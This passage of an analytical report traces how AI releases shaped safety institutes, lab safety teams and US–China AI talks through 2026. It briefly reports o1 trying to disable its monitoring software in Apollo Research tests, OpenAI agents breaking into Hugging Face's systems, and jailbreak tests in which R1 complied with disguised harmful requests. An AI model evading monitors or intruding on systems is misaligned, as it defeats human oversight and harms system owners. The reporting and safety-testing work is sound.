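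Political backing matters at least as much. Britain's institute has survived a change of governing party and three prime ministers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. When Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026, it moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as announced in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. But Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, worried that reorganizing ministries would take a year, or about three generations of AI models, according to Computer Weekly.

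The institute, founded in response to the AI of 2023, now helps inform British leaders about AI, and it helped prompt a further government response in 2026. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee what had persuaded him to act (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. He also cited conversations with AI companies and a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and credited Sunak with founding the institute. His explanation was much more specific than anything ministers offered in April 2023.

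The American center has supporters in Congress but no comparable security. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish it in law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. The bill would make the center harder for a president to dismantle, although the White House could still choose whose advice to follow.

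### Testing without the power to stop a release

Neither institute can order a company to delay a model, repair it or even submit it for testing. Transformer found that the American center had little influence when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, even though its staff seem to have tested one of them days earlier. Presidential advisers and business leaders had more say.

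In a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief in May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds noted that the institute's testing before release hadn't stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Grok's images don't show that the institute's tests are poor, because it mainly studies security threats. But even if a test had predicted the images, Grok's developer would still have decided whether to release it.

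Institutes can have useful influence without legal power. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. Companies have an interest in cooperating with testers who find problems the companies missed. Irving recalled advising on the technical wording of the Seoul commitments during his first days in the job, and seeing research affect government decisions many times. Most of this happened in private, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the research made.

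Cooperation is less reliable when a test could stop an important release. A legal duty to cooperate would help most in those cases. But it could damage the informal relationship that gives the institute early access, if companies began to treat its researchers as inspectors and told them only what the law required. Europe's AI Office will be a useful comparison, since it can demand information and the Commission can fine companies that refuse.

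After his November statement, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies could still refuse the institute's tests. The institute was also preparing proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

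## Safety teams inside the frontier labs, 2023 to 2025

Government institutes rely on AI companies for access to models, and many of the people who know those models best work on the companies' safety teams. McAleese's grant totals don't include these teams. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the companies take safety more seriously, the teams should have gained staff and computing power. Google DeepMind's main safety team nearly doubled in size between the start of 2023 and August 2024. OpenAI, which had released both models, announced an ambitious safety team in July 2023 and closed it ten months later.

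### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, sixteen weeks after releasing GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they warned that AI systems much smarter than people could cause human extinction and that there was no way yet to control them. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

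Companies were training chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which works only while people can recognize a good answer. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system about as capable as a human safety researcher and have it do much of the safety research. Other AI systems would help train it by evaluating answers that people couldn't easily judge. Sutskever and Leike would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether these searches detected them.

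An automated researcher needs a lot of chips, so the plan depended on the promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured. Every $1 billion of secured computing power would have meant $200 million worth for this work, nearly twice the safety grants that McAleese counted for 2024.

The Superalignment team's launch passes the timing test, but the evidence that GPT-4 or ChatGPT caused it is weaker. Sutskever and Leike said they launched it because superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and they didn't cite either release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its leaders had known for months what the model could do. The team's main idea, training AI systems to do alignment research, was also older. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) notes that the company's earlier alignment team was already working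 on it. Leike said most of that team had joined the new one, so Superalignment at first consisted largely of existing staff.

The public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 may still have affected the size of the promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the statement on extinction risk five weeks earlier, and governments were asking companies what they planned to do about that risk. The announcement also invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to start working on it, which could have brought new people into AI safety.

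### Whether the computing power arrived

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six anonymous sources who said the team never got close to that share. It received a much smaller amount through the regular budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior executives routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

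It was never clear exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as it bought more chips.

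In April 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is less than the team would have received if OpenAI had spread the promised computing power evenly over four years. OpenAI could have planned to provide most of it near the end, but it closed the team in the first year. The New Yorker drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who both now run competitors of OpenAI. Kahn's sources had described a similar shortfall two years earlier. This makes the finding more credible, although some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

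OpenAI didn't reply to Kahn, but it later replied to five senators. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), asked whether the company would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what share it was spending on safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years and had always meant it to cover safety work in general, not one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its*, promising at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company".

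This defence is partly right. In July 2023 OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so it never promised the whole 20% to Superalignment. But it did promise the 20% to the problem of controlling superintelligence, and it described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work already under way. If that work now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise largely through work it needs to do anyway to sell its products. It hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check.

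### The departures of 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he didn't formally resign until the following May. According to Kahn, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of his sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the crisis, while another said it had existed from the start.

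Leike and Sutskever resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and reassigned the roughly 25 people who were left. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI folded the team's work into its broader research.

Those 25 people may have kept working on AI safety, but many of their colleagues left OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. AGI is OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but Goldman named ten others who had left, including Leike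 and the co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman. Together with Kokotajlo, they account for most of the drop.

In October 2024, OpenAI closed a smaller team, AGI Readiness, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted to do policy research independently and publish more freely. He wrote that neither the frontier labs nor the world was ready for AGI, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. The company moved his staff to other teams. One staff member, Rosie Campbell, resigned about a month later.

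OpenAI continued to reorganize its safety teams. In October 2023 it set up a Preparedness team to watch for catastrophic risks from its models. It moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024, and in December 2025 it was advertising for a new head of preparedness. OpenAI also created a small Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to help keep the company to its stated purpose, and disbanded it in early 2026.

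OpenAI also formed a safety and security committee in May 2024, which critics dismissed as self-policing because Altman was one of its leaders. He left in September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August, became chair. The committee also gained the power to delay model releases. This gave it more formal authority than Superalignment ever had, although a committee of part-time directors can't replace a research team.

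### Growth at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's main team working on extinction risk reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, for a total of about 90% in under 20 months. Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, said in August 2024 that the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted. That would mean it had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, and so gained at least as many as OpenAI lost by Kokotajlo's count.

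This growth was also somewhat faster than before. Farquhar had estimated that DeepMind had three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016. Growing to between 16 and 26 people six years later meant an increase of about 26% to 43% a year, compared with nearly 50% a year in the later figures. This is consistent with ChatGPT and GPT-4 speeding up hiring, but the two estimates may not count the same kinds of staff. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in April 2023, which may have brought existing Google researchers into the team.

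There is no later headcount for the team. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that work on severe risks from Google's most advanced models has expanded substantially since 2024. Their team did much of this work at first, but many teams across the company now contribute. The people involved have become harder to count as safety has become part of more people's jobs.

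The figures for Anthropic are even less certain. McAleese once estimated that 10 to 40 of its 164 employees worked on safety, and his 2025 table lists 40, so the safety staff could have quadrupled or not grown at all. The 2025 figure looks too low, because Anthropic had more than 1,000 employees by then. At the earlier share, at least 60 to 240 of them would have worked on safety. The share may have fallen as the company hired salespeople and engineers, but it would have had to fall to 4% or less for McAleese's figure to be right. His policy table doesn't list Anthropic.

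### Counting safety staff from outside

AI companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, and the figures that exist cover different groups of people.

| Lab | Date | Staff | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2024 | about 30 | People working on AGI safety, by Kokotajlo's estimate |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | about 16 | The same group, by the same estimate |
| OpenAI | November 2024 | more than 80 | The Safety Systems department |
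| OpenAI | 2025 | 25 | Technical and policy safety staff, by McAleese's estimate |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | The AGI safety team, by its own estimate |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 40 | Technical and policy safety staff, by McAleese's estimate |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40 | Technical safety staff, by McAleese's estimate |

Lilian Weng gave the figure of more than 80 when she left OpenAI in November 2024. After GPT-4's launch, OpenAI had asked her to build a dedicated safety systems team. Much of the team's work concerned models already in use, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. OpenAI may therefore have had more people working on safety of some kind at the end of 2024 than before ChatGPT, even though it had lost about half of those who worked on AGI safety.

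The number of these people who belong in the AI safety field is debatable. The same department may include people trying to prevent severe harm, such as by stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a biological weapon, and people working on lesser problems, such as stopping it from swearing. Google DeepMind's figure of 30 to 50 leaves out staff who work on present-day safety or on making models resistant to manipulation. A broader count could easily be several times larger.

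McAleese's count may be too low for the companies in general. His technical table lists only 85 full-time-equivalent staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, about 14% of the field. In earlier work, he estimated safety spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture by multiplying their estimated number of safety staff by average pay, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices and other costs. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He considered the estimate conservative, since companies probably spend far more than non-profits on computing power. Superalignment's experience suggests that some companies may spend less than they promise.

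### The cuts to ethics teams

Other technology companies cut teams with similar-sounding names. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half its staff in early November, including almost everyone who worked on the ethics of its algorithms. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people, in September 2022. It split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of the members to work on generative AI products. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people.

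These teams mainly worked on harm from products already in use. For example, Twitter's team had examined whether its photo-cropping software favoured some faces over others. Such work is valuable, but it requires different skills from research on whether a future system might escape human control, and the two groups of researchers often belong to different professional communities. By this report's definition, the cuts therefore shouldn't count as a loss to the AI safety field, just as the foundations' $200 million for public-interest AI doesn't count as a gain.

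ChatGPT also can't explain the earliest cuts. Twitter and Meta made their 2022 cuts before OpenAI released it, when many technology companies were reducing staff, and Twitter's followed a change of owner. Microsoft's case is more relevant. It shrank the team to about seven people in October 2022, and an executive told the employees then that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. This pressure came from what Microsoft knew privately about the models, before the public had seen ChatGPT.

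Microsoft said it was still investing in responsible AI through other teams, and its later figures partly support this. In 2024 it reported that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400, though many of them also had other duties. The larger total doesn't show that anyone took over the work of the people it laid off, who had helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products.

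### Why OpenAI's specialists left

Leike blamed commercial pressure, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". ChatGPT's success increased this pressure, because any chip that Superalignment used couldn't serve customers or train the next product. ChatGPT made the public worry about AI, but it may also have made it harder for safety researchers at OpenAI to get computing power. Superalignment didn't exist before ChatGPT, however, so no earlier period can show whether the team would otherwise have got its computing power.

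Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, since Google's safety team nearly doubled while the company was racing to catch up with ChatGPT. Several of those who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, which sells a competing chatbot, so they were apparently willing to work under commercial pressure if they trusted the company's leaders more.

Disputes over leadership better explain the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time before he reached a breaking point. Kokotajlo said he had gradually lost trust in them. He told Goldman that his colleagues had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving together, and that the company's lobbying and communications staff had gained influence over which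 research it could publish. The board crisis worsened the mistrust by removing three directors focused on AGI safety. OpenAI was also becoming more commercial at the time, so the effects of the leadership disputes and of commercialization are hard to separate completely.

Only a few of the people who left gave public reasons. OpenAI had required departing employees to agree not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and promised to change the terms. The threat may still have kept people quiet, so the published complaints may not represent the whole group. Some may have left only because they had better offers.

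OpenAI explained the reorganization by saying that safety work belongs close to the models it is building. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in response to Leike that they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of new models. This meant less theoretical work on controlling systems that didn't exist yet. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this case seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team can easily produce research that nobody uses, and researchers who work alongside product engineers are better placed to get a safeguard into a real system.

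Google DeepMind's safety researchers provide the best support for this argument. Shah and Farquhar explain that their team used to avoid working on the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because the work took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. They now think today's models are similar enough to the systems that might soon speed up AI research for the lessons to carry over, so one group works closely with the Gemini teams. Another group helped install probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, in Google's products. This required changes to many parts of Google's infrastructure, which an isolated research group would have found difficult to make.

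Google DeepMind kept a dedicated safety team while it moved closer to products, but OpenAI dissolved its main one. Leike also complained about computing power and priorities, and moving his researchers to other departments wouldn't necessarily fix those problems. Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed could continue similar projects. That supports the company's account, but he also believed that people focused on AGI safety were losing influence.

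The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun have all argued that fears of AI threatening humanity are overblown. If they are right, OpenAI lost little, and moving staff from hypothetical dangers to current products was sensible. But OpenAI can't easily use this defence, because it warned of human extinction when it announced the team.

### Where the researchers went

Anthropic gained the most from the departures. Leike joined it within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, to lead a team with a similar purpose. Schulman followed in August 2024, though he stayed only about six months, and several other members of OpenAI's safety teams also moved there. An outside observer who counted only OpenAI's losses or only Anthropic's gains could mistake these moves for the whole field shrinking or growing.

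Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and the company raised $1 billion within three months. As with Anthropic's early funding, counting this as AI safety money would be misleading, because the company's purpose is to build superintelligence. Investors were also backing one of the world's best-known AI researchers, whatever they thought about safety.

Others started or joined non-profits. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop and has five staff, according to McAleese's table. Brundage later set up an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies. Campbell joined Eleos, a group that studies whether AI systems could have interests of their own. These organizations are tiny compared with OpenAI, but their staff can criticize AI companies publicly.

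At least one former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, left safety research for finance. He had contributed to the team's announcement, and lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024 in a dispute over an alleged leak, which he denied. He then wrote a widely read essay predicting AGI by about 2027 and started an investment fund based on his views about AI.

Governments also hired former lab researchers, including Paul Christiano at the American institute and Geoffrey Irving at the British one. Collin Burns was one of the researchers who, Goldman reported, had left OpenAI. He went to Anthropic, then directed the American center for four days in 2026.

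These moves probably left the total number of safety researchers much the same, but they changed which companies employed them. OpenAI was still building some of the world's most capable models but had fewer AGI safety specialists to study them before release. Researchers at Anthropic or a government institute can test a finished OpenAI model, but they have much less influence over how OpenAI trains the next one.

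## DeepSeek R1 and the turn to competition with China

AlphaGo, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came from companies in Britain or the United States. DeepSeek R1 came from China, and most of the reaction in Washington was about how to stay ahead of China. R1 therefore helps to test whether a capability shock brings attention to AI safety no matter who causes it. The American government was already changing its AI policy in the week before the public noticed R1, so R1 may not have caused the policy changes that followed.

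### What o1 and R1 showed

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, often correcting mistakes or trying another approach along the way. This helps most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024. By the company's figures, the full o1 solved 74% of problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its standard model, GPT-4o. Developers had mostly improved language models by making them larger, but o1 also did better when it used more computing power on each question.

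Specialists paid attention to OpenAI's o1, but most of the public didn't. OpenAI sold access to the model and hid most of its reasoning from customers. The safety response was small and technical. The British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 before its full release in December, and Apollo Research found that in a few test scenarios the model tried to switch off the software monitoring it.

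DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the same contest, against 79.2% for the latest o1, so R1 was hardly more capable than a model that had been on sale for weeks. But anyone could download R1's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for output text. DeepSeek also published its training method, while OpenAI had kept its own secret.

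DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the model had no worked examples to copy, and that simple rules rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the final model fixed this by starting with a few thousand readable examples. DeepSeek then alternated trial-and-error training with training on good answers, and finally rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless.

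Some specialists thought R1-Zero mattered more than R1, because it suggested that models could learn to reason without copying people. Most people who tried the free app in January had never watched a model reason, so R1 was a capability shock for them, even though o1 had shown specialists much the same ability four months earlier. Politicians and investors were more surprised by where R1 came from and how little it seemed to have cost.

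### What cost $5.6 million

The $5.6 million that news reports often gave as R1's training cost predated R1 by a month and was for V3, the model DeepSeek later turned into R1. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported the figure in December 2024 for a model at about GPT-4's level. The company had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

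The figure therefore covers one successful training run. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called it "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The bank's complaint applies better to the news coverage than to DeepSeek, which had listed most of these exclusions in its own report. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again counting only chip time.

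Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's 2024 models, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. That is a real saving, but training costs for a given level of ability were already falling every year. The popular comparison set DeepSeek's $6 million training cost against the billions that American companies were spending in total.

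### The order of events

On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% the next day, according to Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025). That evening President Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, although he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

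| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and reports its training cost |
| Early January 2025 | Amodei and the former official Matt Pottinger call for tighter chip controls |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's order on AI safety |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres |
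| 23 January | Trump orders a plan to secure American dominance in AI |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by 17% |
| 29 January | Amodei publishes his essay on DeepSeek |
| 11 February | Vice President Vance speaks in Paris |
| March | AI companies send proposals for the government's AI plan |

R1 can't have caused the first week of Trump's AI policy. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, and a $500 billion building plan takes more than a day to negotiate. Race framing, which presents AI mainly as a contest that one country must win, was older still. Biden's government had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as people.

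It is harder to tell whether R1 influenced Vance's speech at the Paris summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. The speech came two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell, so the timing fits, but Vance did not give R1 as a reason. He attacked European regulation and warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. As a senator in 2024 he had already argued that large technology companies wanted safety rules to keep out competitors, so he would probably have given much the same speech without R1.

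### What people used R1 to justify

R1 gave people new evidence for policies they already supported. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* points out that Amodei had argued for stricter chip controls shortly before R1. In his essay, he wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models for the moment because the method was new and still cheap to apply, but that this would end as the leaders spent more. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and millions of chips. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI.

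Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, draws the opposite conclusion from the release. It argues that the restrictions may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Both arguments could be partly right, since a company can become more efficient and still be held back by a shortage of chips.

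A sharper objection, which appears alongside the extracts from Amodei's essay, is that China could steal the first very powerful models, so export controls would not keep them in American hands. One reply is that China would still lack the chips to run enough copies. The disagreement depends partly on how well American companies protect their weights, which is also a safety question. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects to the framing, arguing that American and Chinese dominance are not the only choices.

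Companies also cited DeepSeek in their proposals for the government's AI plan. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and said that America's lead was narrowing. It asked the government to shield AI companies from state laws and to let them train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI had given a similar warning about China in a policy paper a week before R1's release, so R1 strengthened an argument it was already making. Anthropic told the government that R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones. It asked the government to tighten chip controls, but also to keep and strengthen its ability to test AI models.

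Even the support for chip controls didn't last. Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited DeepSeek when he called for stronger controls, as McKay reports in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it relented in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. The administration still talked about winning the competition with China, but it had decided that selling chips was compatible with that.

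### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, disguised to get past its safeguards. R1 complied with all of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%. But Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, complied with 96%, so the test was poor evidence that Chinese models in particular were dangerous.

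Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out information about biological weapons. He didn't think the model was dangerous yet but thought later ones might be. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so independent tests are better evidence.

The American government's testing centre published its own evaluation in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick presented the results as a reason to rely on American AI. The evaluation was useful safety work that also served the competition with China. R1 clearly led to this kind of testing, but the centre's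 budget didn't grow.

Several other governments restricted DeepSeek's app. Italy blocked it over the handling of personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices. These measures protect privacy and official secrets but do little to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

Open weights raised a more serious concern, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train away its safeguards. R1 made this concern more pressing because the best freely available models were now close to the best commercial ones. Yet the main result was more open models. Days after the market fell, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, and in August 2025 the company released two open models. Before the release, its researchers took one new precaution by training the larger model to be harmful, to see how dangerous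 someone else could make it.

There is little sign that R1 brought new people or money into AI safety. Applications to MATS grew unusually slowly for summer 2025, and Coefficient Giving didn't mention R1 when it explained why it was spending more.

### Chinese safety bodies

Most of the new Chinese AI safety institutions predate R1, so they don't show that it moved China towards AI safety, which would have been an important response that American grant figures miss. A Beijing institute for AI safety and governance opened in September 2024, the same month that a national standards committee published a framework for managing AI risks. In December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and disclose more about safety.

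The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after R1. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and government-linked institutes, and represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Getting these organizations to agree must have taken longer than three weeks. The summit and the American and British safety institutes of 2023 are more likely than R1 to have prompted the association's creation.

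R1's fame may have made DeepSeek more open about safety. The company released R1 a month after signing the commitments but gave no detailed account of safety tests. It added one, in response to reviewers, to the revised R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. A less famous model might not have received that scrutiny.

### Why a rival's success had a different effect

When GPT-4 came out, no foreign rival had anything as good, so people alarmed by it had to ask whether its makers could control what they built next. Americans alarmed by R1 could worry instead about falling behind China, and the remedy for that is to build faster. A shock from a rival therefore tends to direct attention towards competition, and leaves less room for fears of losing control of AI than a domestic shock does.

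o1 and R1 had similar abilities and very different political effects, which supports this explanation. But they also differed in price and availability, share prices crashed only after R1, and Trump had replaced Biden by the time R1 came out. These causes can't be separated because R1 was the only shock of this size to come from China.

The country a capability shock comes from doesn't by itself determine how people react. GPT-4 was American, but in 2023 many opponents of the pause letter argued that a pause would let China catch up.

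Competition can also raise attention to AI risk. Officials who would ignore a warning about AI in general may fund tests of a Chinese model, and the same tests work equally well on American models. The government's AI plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", but it included work for the testing centre on evaluating advanced models for national-security risks, as well as research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Some supporters of chip controls also argue that a long lead would give American companies time to slow down if a model proved dangerous.

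The evidence that competition with China has helped AI safety is stronger for testing than for slowing down. Competition helped give the American centre a purpose that Trump's officials could support. But a leading country can be cautious only if it is willing to lose some of its lead. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the United States as ahead and added, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

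### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China had discussed AI before R1. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led a new dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, which meant they were now discussing AI safety alongside tariffs.

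At Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but didn't adopt it.

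The incident channel reflects a different fear from the one R1 provoked. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* connects it to AI agents that broke into computer systems, including the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that another such break-in would be a likely reason to use the channel. American companies built the agents in the best-known cases, which fits the idea that shocks from a country's own side draw attention to control. However, the announcements don't give an incident as the reason for creating the channel, and public pressure for regulation had also been growing for weeks.

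The framing of AI as a race continued during the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In the same article, Bessent says he expects the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, closing a way for Chinese companies to rent computing power they couldn't buy. China objected, but at the meeting Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

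Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said that "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference.

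The two governments were willing to discuss accidents and human control as long as neither had to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. Triolo said that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. The two sides set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

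## Whether later model releases drew smaller responses

The pause letter and the statement on extinction risk both appeared within eleven weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5 could do much more than GPT-4, but neither drew a similar response. One explanation is habituation, meaning that people react less to each new shock as they get used to them.

### What habituation would look like

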